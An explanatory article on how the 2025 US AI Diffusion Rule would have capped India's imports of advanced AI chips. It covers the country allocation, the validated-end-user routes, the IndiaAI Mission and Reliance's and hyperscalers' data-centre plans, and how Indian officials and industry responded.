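# India's Tier 2 status under the US AI Diffusion Rule

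## What did the AI Diffusion Rule allow India to buy?

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was a US export regulation that put a worldwide licence requirement on the most powerful AI chips and limited how much computing power most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it two days later. India fell into a large middle group of countries, known as Tier 2, that were neither favoured allies nor under a US arms embargo. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule, so they never had to follow the limits described here.

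Under the AI Diffusion Rule, India could buy roughly 50,000 chips over three years through ordinary export licences. This is the figure most often cited for India, but it covers only one route. Indian companies had other routes, some of which allowed many more chips, and foreign cloud companies could bring in their own.

### The position before 2025

BIS first required a licence for advanced AI chips in October 2022, for shipments to China and to certain blacklisted firms. A year later it extended the requirement to Country Groups D:1 (countries that raise national-security concerns), D:4 (countries that raise missile-technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo) in the export regulations. Countries that also belonged to the partner groups A:5 or A:6 stayed exempt.

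India was in none of the three restricted groups. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Designed to Protect American AI* (2025), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, lists the D:5 countries, and India is not among them. BIS had also placed India in A:5 in August 2018. An Indian company could therefore generally import any number of H100s, the Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) that the industry used as its standard of comparison, without a licence. The main exception was that BIS required a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

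The new rule formally ended that freedom. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described the older controls as "a simple line drawn around China and a small handful of countries". The new rule covered every country, but countries differed in how easily their buyers could get a licence or avoid needing one.

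### Where the rule put India

Buyers in 18 places could generally buy the chips without a licence once they had certified how they would use them. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. For Macau and the D:5 countries, BIS kept its presumption that it would refuse a licence. Buyers everywhere else faced limits on how many chips they could buy. These places made up most of the world, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", as Rhodium Group put it in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

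Lawyers, journalists and analysts supplied the label "tier", which does not appear in the rule's preamble or its licensing provisions. Those identify countries only by the lists they are on. Eligibility for the licence-free exception depended on ownership as well as location, so a data centre in Germany could not use it if its ultimate parent company was Indian.

BIS wanted to stop China and other countries of concern from obtaining the most advanced AI models, or the large clusters of chips needed to train them. It pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries with no licence requirement, which is the reason for covering a country like India. BIS also wanted the US to keep its lead in AI. In a statement released with the rule, the White House added that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

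To join the favoured group, a country needed government measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. It also needed what BIS called an ecosystem that would encourage firms to use advanced AI to support the security and foreign-policy interests the US shares with its allies and partners. BIS published no scores against these criteria, and neither BIS nor the White House gave a reason specific to India when they announced the rule.

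Outside experts speculated about why India was placed in Tier 2, and Hsiao collected some of their views in *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties*, for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. Bhaskar Chakravorti of the Fletcher School thought India's relationship with Russia made Washington wary of unrestricted access. Scott Jones of the Stimson Center cited reports that Indian companies had helped Russia during the war in Ukraine, and judged that India lagged behind the best-regulated countries in handling sensitive technology. Jones thought the placement was temporary, and Richard Rossow of the Center for Strategic and International Studies considered India a strong candidate for later inclusion.

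Jones's explanation fits the diversion criterion best, but no official source confirms it. Switzerland and Singapore were also left off the list, so India could have been excluded without any particular grievance against it. BIS named the countries it favoured, and any other country not under embargo was capped by default.

### From computing power to chips

BIS wrote its limits in total processing performance (TPP) because chips differ so much in power, as lawyers at Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formula appears in the technical notes to export classification 3A090, the entry that defines controlled AI chips:

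TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. In practice, TPP is the chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP. The basic limit for each Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP, and 790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 is about 49,900, which is where the figure of 50,000 comes from.

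The same allowance covered far fewer of a newer chip. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 ...?*, Satya Shoova Sahu and Ashwin Prasad Rao (2025) of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, rated Nvidia's B200 at about 2.2 times the TPP of an H100. At that ratio, India's 790 million TPP would have covered some 22,000 or 23,000 B200s, with the same total computing power as the larger number of H100s.

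Chips below the control threshold did not count towards India's allowance. The threshold was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high enough performance per square millimetre. Nvidia's H20 fell below the threshold, as Rhodium Group observed, so India could import H20s without using any of its allowance.

Two published conversions are wrong. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA) in New Delhi, gives India only about 25,000 chips, half the correct number. It uses the H100's "sparse" speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which yields 31,664 TPP per chip. Sparse speed applies when a model's data contain zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. The institute based its argument on a technical note under which exporters must use the highest rate theoretically possible and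 assume the highest value the manufacturer claims. Read alone, that note does seem to favour the sparse figure.

In the next note, however, BIS specified that the TPP of a chip that can process both sparse and dense data is the value for dense data, "without sparsity". The engineering also supports using the dense value. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates the H100's dense figure from its 528 arithmetic units and its clock speed, and gets 989 trillion operations per second. He adds that Nvidia doubles this number for sparse work even though the chip does not do twice as much arithmetic. The correct conversion is therefore about 50,000 H100s.

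The other mistake was the type of chip. *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (The Diplomat, 2025) put the limit at about 50,000 A100s. The A100, the H100's predecessor, rates roughly 5,000 TPP, so the limit of 790 million TPP would have covered nearly 160,000 of them.

### The routes open to Indian buyers

The country allocation was one of five ways to bring controlled chips into India. The table compares them, with ceilings in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power).

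| Route | Who could use it | Ceiling | H100-equivalents | Counted against the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Buyers without validated status | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025–2027; up to double with a government agreement | 50,000; up to 100,000 | Yes |
| Small-order exception | Any eligible buyer | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | 1,700 | No |
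| National Validated End User | An approved company, for data centres in India | 1,582.5 million TPP at end of 2025; 4,272.75 million at end of 2026; 5,064 million in 2027; per company | 100,000; 270,000; 320,000 | No |
| Universal Validated End User | An approved company based in the US or a favoured ally | 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in India | Varies by company | No |
| General validated end user | Approved users in India or China | None stated | – | Not addressed |

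Some uses needed none of these routes. BIS put no new restriction on Indian users who accessed advanced models over the internet. It also made separate exceptions for chips going to private manufacturers for development, production or storage, and for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards.

A supplier without another route had to use India's country allocation, which meant applying to BIS for a licence and attaching a firm purchase order. BIS would presume approval until licensed shipments to India reached 790 million TPP, and after that it would refuse. Licences generally lasted a year. Sahu and Rao described the quota as first come, first served, which fits, since BIS reserved no share for any buyer or sector.

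The 790 million covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Under the regulation, officials add up licences cumulatively from 2025, and the preamble calls the figure a maximum for the entire period. So India could not have bought 50,000 H100s in 2025 and another 50,000 in 2026. Some readers took the figure for an annual allowance, and BIS added to the confusion by writing in another passage of the preamble that officials would add up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year". However, the limit applied to chips in place, so a chip that failed or was resold abroad freed up room for another. Chips that India had imported before 2025 did not count. BIS set no figure for the years after 2027 and planned to review the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

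India could have raised the ceiling to as much as double, 1,580 million TPP, by giving Washington assurances that it would protect the chips. The White House described these arrangements more broadly, as aligning a country's export control, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the US. When BIS published the rule, it listed no countries as having given such assurances.

Any eligible buyer could place small orders without a licence, up to a total of 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and collect a signed statement that the buyer was still under its limit. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not get around it by ordering through subsidiaries. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify.

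The rule set no national ceiling on these orders, which makes the exception more generous than it looks. Ten Indian companies that each imported the maximum every year from 2025 to 2027 would together have imported 807 million TPP. That is slightly more than the entire country allocation, and none of it would have counted against that allocation.

A company that wanted to build at scale could apply to BIS for **National Validated End User (NVEU) status**, which would let it import chips for data centres in one named country. Its ceiling rose each quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. A single NVEU could have held twice the country allocation by the end of 2025 and more than six times that allocation in 2027. Each approved company had its own ceiling, and several could operate in India at once. BIS set the ceilings to stay about twelve months, or one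 generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

These chips did not reduce what other Indian buyers could get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's question-and-answer document, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gives the example of a company whose licensed imports count against its host country's allocation until it gains NVEU status, when it moves to a separate allocation of its own. The 50,000 figure was therefore not a ceiling on all Indian imports. Hsiao mistakenly reported 320,000 GPUs as the amount that a country such as India could buy, when it was the ceiling for each approved company.

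The price of this status was a long list of security conditions:

- The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security levels for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year.
- The rooms that held the servers could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
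- The company had to vet everyone with unescorted access and avoid ties to the military and intelligence bodies that US export rules single out.
- It had to remove from its supply chain any advanced chips and networking equipment made by firms based in China or another D:5 country.
- It had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, and report its chip holdings twice a year.
- It had to show that it could verify that the chips were still in India, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

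BIS allowed until 15 January 2026 for the most demanding items, which covered the security of chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel.

BIS was inconsistent about whether the Indian government also had to sign something. Under the application procedure, the US "may" seek assurances from the host government before it approves a company. Under the security guidelines, a company from outside the favoured group is eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the US, and BIS may revoke the company's status if either government withdraws. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that any company would win approval without an understanding between the two governments. That seems right given the quantities involved, and it means the largest quota open to an Indian-owned company depended on diplomacy as well as on the company's own security.

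Companies based in the US or one of the 18 favoured places could apply for **Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status**, a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries. This was the natural route for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An approved company could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

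The number of chips this allowed in India depended on the company's size. A company that owned a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have installed 70,000 in India, more than the whole country allocation, and a second hyperscaler could have done the same. But under the 25 per cent limit, a company could fill its 7 per cent quota in at most three countries, so India would have competed with the Gulf states and South-East Asia for that capacity. Foreign companies would also have owned the chips, and Indian customers would have rented time on them.

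Under either kind of data-centre approval, a company needed separate permission to train a model above BIS's control threshold in India, or to rent chips to an Indian firm for that purpose. The threshold covered models whose parameters are unpublished and whose training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Approved companies could run finished models for customers without restriction.

The **general validated end-user programme**, which dates from 2007, lets approved users receive a range of controlled goods without individual licences. BIS kept it open only to China and India. MP-IDSA read the listing as bringing broader allowances but also as a sign of continued American caution. Sahu and Rao considered the programme's relevance unclear and noted that BIS had not explained how it would interact with the NVEU ceilings. Without that explanation, no Indian company could safely have planned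 a data centre around the programme.

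## Would the caps have held back India's AI computing plans?

The caps would not have stopped the Indian government from reaching its first target of 10,000 GPUs, but they would have restricted private companies more. Reliance, which is building a very large AI data centre in Gujarat, would have needed special approval from Washington, and even then it could not have filled a one-gigawatt site with its own chips by the end of 2027. The limits would probably have constrained mid-sized Indian cloud companies in 2026 or 2027.

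### The government's programme

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion). It set aside 44 per cent of this, ₹4,563 crore, for computing, according to Hindustan Times' *10 Firms Set to Provide 14K GPUs*. The money was meant to provide more than 10,000 GPUs over five years. Cloud companies own the chips and rent them at agreed prices to start-ups, researchers and public bodies, and the mission pays part of the bill. BIS applied the rule based on who owned the chips, so each cloud company would have had to find its own permitted way to import them.

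The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) opened the price bids on 22 January 2025, nine days after BIS issued the rule. Ten companies had qualified, among them Jio Platforms (part of Reliance), Tata Communications, Yotta Data Services and E2E Networks. They offered 18,693 GPUs, nearly twice the target. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) lists the types:

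- Nvidia's H100, H200, A100, L40S and L4
- AMD's MI300X and MI325X
- Intel's Gaudi 2
- Amazon's Inferentia2 and Trainium

To join the scheme, a company had to match the lowest bid for each type of chip by 14 February. Companies matched it for 14,517 GPUs, the government told parliament in March (Rajya Sabha, *Democratization of AI Infrastructure*, 2025). About 70 per cent were high-end chips such as the H100. Yotta committed the most, with 8,192 H100s and 1,024 L40S chips (Yotta, 2025). CIO Insider reported that Amazon's Indian partners committed 1,200 of Amazon's own lower-end chips but declined to match the lowest price on 2,400 H100s.

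Some of the eligible chips might not have needed a licence. MeitY first required each chip to perform at least 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, then halved this minimum in September 2024 after smaller firms complained, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*. Under the BIS formula, the original minimum equals 4,800 TPP, which is the main threshold for export control, and the new minimum equals 2,400. A chip at the new minimum would not have needed a licence unless it met the separate threshold for dense chips.

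The lowest bids averaged ₹115 per GPU-hour. The mission pays up to 40 per cent of the cost for eligible users, which can lower the price to about ₹69. The government usually advertises a higher figure. *India’s AI Revolution* (2025), from the official Press Information Bureau, gives a subsidised rate of ₹100 an hour, compared with $2.50 to $3 abroad. The ₹100 rate is close to the subsidised price of a single H100 from E2E, which bid ₹170 before the subsidy.

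Ten thousand H100s come to 158 million TPP, a fifth of India's country allocation of 790 million. For this reason, Grover (2025) concluded in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*, three days after the rule came out, that the cap would not affect the mission. That was right for the original target, but the mission soon outgrew it. The national total had passed 34,000 GPUs by 30 May 2025, according to PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The latest official figure is more than 38,000, from Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a page updated in November 2026.

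If all of those 38,000 were H100s, they would have used about three-quarters of the country allocation. If 70 per cent were H100s and the rest were similar to the older A100, the share would have been about 60 per cent. All other Indian buyers without validated status would have had to share the remainder, enough for only 12,000 to 20,000 H100s, until the end of 2027. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country, so buyers could have seen how much was left and would have had good reason to order early.

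Two parts of the rule would have eased the pressure. First, chips already in India before 2025 did not count against the caps. A senior official told Agrawal (2025) in February that more than 10,000 of the mission's GPUs were already available. That figure was probably too high, since Yotta had promised its share in phases and had installed only about half by the middle of the year. Second, the exception for small orders would have covered some suppliers. In mid-2025 Jio was buying 752 H200s and 268 MI300Xs, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so it counts as one H100. Even if each MI300X counted as two, the order would have come to fewer than 1,300 H100-equivalents, within the exception's annual limit of 1,700 if the rest of the Reliance group bought little else under it. The 4,096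 H100s that Yotta received in early May for the start-up Sarvam's language model were too many for the exception and equalled 8 per cent of the country allocation.

The mission's own budget set a similar limit. At the average price, a 40 per cent subsidy costs ₹46 per GPU-hour. The whole computing budget would subsidise about 990 million GPU-hours at that rate, enough to run some 38,000 GPUs continuously for the three years of the suppliers' contracts. Without more money, the mission was unlikely to exhaust the country allocation by itself.

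### Private plans

Private companies were planning on a larger scale. In October 2024 Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Mumbai that a major Reliance data centre would use Nvidia's new Blackwell chips (Fortune, 2024). Reliance was already building a one-gigawatt site at Jamnagar, in Gujarat. Nvidia had also named Reliance and Tata Communications as partners in building AI infrastructure in India. By January 2025 Tata Communications was running its AI cloud on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, according to a press report in a stock-exchange filing by the state-owned lender IREDA (2025).

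Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* named these companies as the most likely to suffer, warning that the Jamnagar project might be set back and that Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E could fall behind American competitors. The article wrongly treated the 50,000-chip limit as annual, so it probably understated how tight the country allocation was. On the other hand, it omitted the much higher ceilings for National Validated End Users (NVEUs).

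NVEU status mattered most to Reliance. As an Indian company, it could not apply for the universal status open to American cloud companies, and its plans were far too big for the country allocation. Yotta was in a more awkward position because it had outgrown the small-order exception but had a much smaller business than Reliance over which to spread the cost of guards, audits and American security standards. Its 8,192 H100s for the mission would have taken 16 per cent of the country allocation if it had imported them all under ordinary licences.

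### How much of a gigawatt would have fitted?

A rough comparison of the NVEU ceiling with a one-gigawatt data centre depends mainly on how much power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. Huang has equated ten gigawatts with four to five million GPUs, or 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt supports 500,000 chips.

The chip in this example is the Blackwell Ultra in Nvidia's GB300 systems, the type Reliance is now installing. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 at 1,080 petaflops for 4-bit numbers without the sparsity shortcut, or 15 petaflops per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* gives the same figure. Fifteen petaflops is 15,000 trillion operations per second, so:

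15,000 × 4 bits = 60,000 TPP per chip

500,000 chips × 60,000 TPP = 30 billion TPP

30 billion ÷ 5.064 billion (the NVEU ceiling for 2027) ≈ 5.9

A full gigawatt of data center capacity would have held almost six times as much computing power as one approved company could have imported. If each chip used 2.5 kilowatts, it would have held just under five times as much.

The 4-bit figure overstates the newer chip's practical advantage. H100s cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers, and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress in Washington, argues that developers still do most of their work in 8-bit, where the Blackwell Ultra runs at a third of its 4-bit speed. At 8-bit, each chip scores 40,000 TPP and the gigawatt comes to four times the ceiling. BIS would have used the higher score, because its formula uses the bit length that gives the largest result,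 so buyers would have used up their quotas on 4-bit performance that many did not yet need.

The 2027 ceiling would have covered about 84,000 of these chips, enough for a data centre of roughly 170 megawatts. India's entire country allocation would have covered about 13,000, enough for 26 megawatts.

However, Reliance did not plan to fill a gigawatt by 2027. In June 2026 it told shareholders that it expected to commission the first 120 megawatts at Jamnagar by the end of the year (Business Today, *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar*, 2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, 120 megawatts would power 60,000 chips with a total of 3.6 billion TPP, or about 227,000 H100-equivalents. Reliance's own estimate for the completed phase is more than 200,000 (Republic World, *Reliance Jio Unveils Sovereign AI Backbone in Jamnagar*). Both figures are below the NVEU ceiling of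 270,000 for the end of 2026. With approval, Reliance could have built its first phase on time, but the ceiling would have begun to limit further expansion soon afterwards.

### The hyperscalers' 7 per cent

For an approved American cloud company, the 7 per cent limit would have applied to all its Indian sites combined. Google would have had the highest limit. It owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Seven per cent of that is 350,000, seven times India's country allocation and slightly more than the highest NVEU ceiling.

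Google has since announced a project that would need much more than this. It committed $15 billion over five years to an AI data centre in Andhra Pradesh, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, and Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre* describes the project as a gigawatt-scale hub. One gigawatt of hardware as powerful as Nvidia's latest would amount to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. To stay within 7 per cent, Google would have to own 27 million worldwide, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate. But the investment runs well past 2027, and the limit would have risen as Google added chips elsewhere, so the pace of building in India would have depended on the company's growth in other countries.

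Meta's plans are a closer test. In June 2026 Reliance agreed to build and run a 168-megawatt data centre for Meta at Jamnagar (Energetica India, *Reliance to Develop 168 MW Data Centre for Meta in Jamnagar, Gujarat*). If Meta owned the chips, they would have counted against its limit, not Reliance's. The site would hold about 320,000 H100-equivalents if filled with current chips, and Meta would need 4.5 million worldwide to keep that within 7 per cent of its total. Epoch AI estimated that Google had about 5 million, more than Meta, so Meta might have had to fill the building gradually. It might also have applied for NVEU status in India, which BIS opened, with some limitations, to companies based anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo.

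### What happened between January and May 2025

Shares in some Indian AI firms fell sharply in the weeks after the rule, but the rule was probably not the main cause. On 28 January the server maker Netweb Technologies and the data-centre developer Anant Raj fell by as much as 20 per cent. *DeepSeek impact* (Nahar, 2025) attributed this to the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, whose emergence had just made Nvidia's shares collapse. Investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips.

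The longer decline is harder to explain. Netweb's shares lost 48 per cent in about two weeks, starting just after BIS issued the rule. Das (2025), in *Chips, Stargate, DeepSeek keep Indian AI cos on edge*, grouped the chip controls with two other shocks, DeepSeek and President Trump's newly announced $500 billion plan for American data centres, Stargate. Because the three came so close together, share prices alone cannot show how much of the fall was due to the rule. On an earnings call a week after the rule came out, Netweb Technologies (2025) still described its pipeline and order book as strong.

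There is no documented case of a company delaying or cancelling an Indian project because of the rule. Reliance seems to have grown more ambitious. Within two weeks of the rule, Outlook Business' *Reliance Unveils World's Largest Data Centre in Jamnagar, Post Trump's Stargate Reveal* reported that Reliance was planning what might be the world's largest data centre. In February, when the mission's suppliers already knew about the caps, they agreed to match the lowest prices. A company that expected a severe shortage would have had reason to hold out for higher prices.

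There is also no documented case of a company bringing a project forward, although BIS had given buyers a reason to hurry by letting them import without a new licence until 15 May. Shipments already on their way that day had until 16 June to arrive. Yotta received its 4,096 H100s in this period, but the mission had allotted them to Sarvam, and there is no sign that Yotta rushed the order.

### Would India have reached the caps?

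Later growth only partly tests whether the caps would have held India back, because companies placed most of these orders after BIS had stopped enforcing the rule, and they might have bought less, or sooner, under a quota. Announced totals also far exceed installed hardware. In June 2025 the mission had approved 34,333 GPUs, but suppliers had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The table therefore gives the status of each project. It counts each of the mission's GPUs as one H100, and the figures for Meta and for the sites in Andhra Pradesh assume 2 kilowatts per chip.

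| Project | Status | H100-equivalents | Limit that would have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, June 2025 | Installed | 17,300 | Mostly the country allocation: 50,000 |
| IndiaAI Mission, November 2026 | Available through the mission's portal | 38,000 | Mostly the country allocation: 50,000 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar, initial chips | Being set up in June 2026 | 75,000 | NVEU: 270,000 at end of 2026 |
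| Reliance, Jamnagar, full 120 MW | Planned | 200,000 | NVEU: 320,000 in 2027 |
| Meta, Jamnagar, 168 MW | Agreed | 320,000 | 7 per cent of Meta's total |
| Google, Andhra Pradesh, about 1 GW | Announced | 1.9 million | 7 per cent of Google's total |
| Reliance, Andhra Pradesh, 1 GW | Preliminary agreement with the state | 1.9 million | NVEU: 320,000 in 2027, shared with Jamnagar |

Reliance calculated the 75,000 figure "on an AI-inference basis", Outlook Business reported, meaning for running finished models and not for training them. BIS might have arrived at a different number. In February 2026 Mukesh Ambani made Reliance's biggest promise, ₹10 lakh crore (₹10 trillion) over seven years, according to DeshGujarat's *First 120 MW phase of Jamnagar AI data centre to go live* (2026), but he did not tie the sum to a number of chips.

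Without NVEU approval for Reliance, India would almost certainly have reached its country allocation by the end of 2026. The mission's GPUs and the initial chips at Jamnagar total about 113,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 100,000 India could have had even if a government agreement had doubled its allocation. With approval, Reliance's chips would not have counted against the allocation. The mission's GPUs would have made up most of the rest, and companies such as Yotta and E2E would probably have run short of chips during 2027 as they tried to expand commercially.

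No Indian company is known to have installed or ordered enough chips by late 2026 to exceed the NVEU ceiling. For the largest projects, whether Washington approved the company would have mattered more than the size of the quota, at least until 2027.

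## How did Indian officials and industry respond?

Indian officials said little about the AI Diffusion Rule in public. Most reports of their concerns came from unnamed sources, who expected little immediate harm and planned to raise the matter with the Trump administration. Industry leaders spoke more openly. They also thought India could cope in the short term, but worried about licences and very large data centres later on. Several of their complaints were consistent with the rule's text, but in others they misread its limits.

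### The government's response

A week before BIS issued the rule, Washington and New Delhi seemed to be moving towards looser controls. On 6 January 2025 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, met Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Sullivan's Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, in New Delhi. In a fact sheet on the visit, the White House announced steps to take Indian nuclear entities off a US restricted list. It also said the two governments were developing a framework for promoting investment in AI and "aligning protections around the diffusion of AI technology".

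That wording resembles the assurances the rule later required from any country that wanted its allocation doubled, so US officials may already have had such a deal with India in mind. But the framework was still under negotiation, and the White House did not mention the coming cap on chips.

Three days after the rule came out, unnamed official sources told the news agency PTI that several ministries, including commerce and electronics, were looking into it. The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources* (2025) quotes them as saying, "We are evaluating the impact." BIS had already issued the rule, which PTI called a proposal, but the incoming administration had until May to change it before exporters had to comply.

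Another unnamed official told The Economic Times, in comments quoted by Outlook Business, that MeitY and Doval's office had assessed the implications and planned to raise them through the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a US-Indian programme led by the two national security advisers. The official said it was "not an immediate crisis". On 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration, *Modi Government Will Discuss AI Chip Export Curbs with Trump Soon* (Agarwal, 2025) reported that India would take its concerns to the new administration.

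In public, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw talked mainly about how many chips India already had. Shortly after the IndiaAI Mission's first tender closed, he said that 10,000 of about 18,000 GPUs were available, according to Daily Excelsior's *India may get own GPU in 3-5 years*. On 7 February he told the upper house of Parliament that bidders had already installed 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs they had offered, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). He did not mention the US rule, and the question had not asked about it. Even if his number was generous, it helps explain why officials were calm, since chips that had reached India before 2025 did not count against the caps.

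In the clearest official statement about negotiations, Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, told the Financial Express that India was in talks with the US to ease the curbs, according to Telecomlive's *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*. The extract is undated, but Singh gave the interview before the mission launched its datasets platform, so it is probably from the first weeks of 2025.

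Modi and Trump met at the White House on 13 February and announced a technology partnership called TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). They promised a joint roadmap for building AI infrastructure. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, set out its three goals:

- to speed up the building of American-made AI infrastructure in India
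- to remove constraints on financing, building, powering and connecting it
- to support new AI models and applications

The list of constraints did not include export controls. Still, the first goal gave India a good argument against the caps, because the US could hardly speed up sales of American AI equipment to India while limiting the chips in it.

The Foreign Ministry was just as indirect that day. Junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh said in a written answer to Parliament that work under iCET included "addressing regulatory restrictions" in AI and high-performance computing, but he did not name any restriction (Ministry of External Affairs, *India's Position Amongst Global Technological Competitors*, 2025).

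On 12 March two members of Parliament, Praniti Shinde and Kalyan Kale, asked whether the government had assessed how the American curbs would affect AI development, GPU access and GPU costs. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied in MeitY's *एआई चिपों पर अमरीकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* (2025), a Hindi document whose title means "Impact of US export restrictions on AI chips". He described the mission's GPUs, India's subsidies for chip-making and its agreements with companies such as Microsoft and IBM. He did not say whether the government had made an assessment, although the unnamed official had told The Economic Times in January that officials had made one.

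After Vice President JD Vance visited India in April, India was considering new negotiations to lift the cap, according to unnamed insiders cited in The Mainstream's *India is exploring talks with the US to ease the Biden-era cap* (2025). If so, the earlier talks had probably produced no result.

In July, after the US had abandoned the rule, the opposition MP Asaduddin Owaisi asked whether India had sought a better classification or an exemption. In his reply, MeitY's *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी निर्बंधनों का प्रभाव* (2025), Prasada said only that Washington had issued the rule on 15 January and rescinded it on 13 May. The rest of the reply was about India's AI strategy. In March 2026, another MP asked for an assessment of US chip controls, and Prasada gave a similar answer in MeitY's *देश के विकास पर अमेरिकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* (2026).

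Despite this reticence, India had been dissatisfied with its classification, according to December 2025 remarks by Rudra Chaudhuri, then Carnegie India's director, reported in LatestLY's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation*. Officials may have preferred to press their case privately while a new administration decided what to do with its predecessor's rule.

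### The industry's complaints

Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association (IESA), was the most widely quoted industry figure. He expected little effect in the short term but thought that uncertainty over licences and trade negotiations could hold back large projects. In his statement to Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls* (2025), he argued that Indian companies stood a good chance of winning NVEU approval because India did not re-export computing chips or manufacture advanced ones, and because Nvidia and AMD had large design centres there.

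Chandak was gloomier in India Seatrade News' *US tightens chip exports*. He said India would need a national end-user licence to import AI chips, and he described that licence's ceilings, which rise from 100,000 chips in 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, as limits for the whole country. He warned that these limits would soon become a deterrent, and the outlet reported his concern for start-ups and universities. He called the policy a "double-edged sword" and said MeitY had already received one representation about it.

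Both of his premises were wrong. The ceilings applied to each approved company, and a buyer did not need NVEU status for an ordinary licence or a small order. Start-ups and universities could have used the small-order exception, and most would have rented computing power anyway.

His warning about the largest companies was sounder. He told Digital Terminal that any Indian conglomerate could run into the quantity cap as it grew. In remarks that Hsiao collected, he said data centres with several hundred thousand GPUs might face delays or have to scale down, which would give global companies an advantage over Indian ones. That fits the rule, since Google's 7 per cent limit alone was slightly higher than any Indian company's ceiling. Sajai Singh, a lawyer at the Indian firm JSA, said that even if Reliance's subsidiary Jio obtained the GPUs it wanted, limited supply could stop it from expanding,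 and licensing could add costs and delays.

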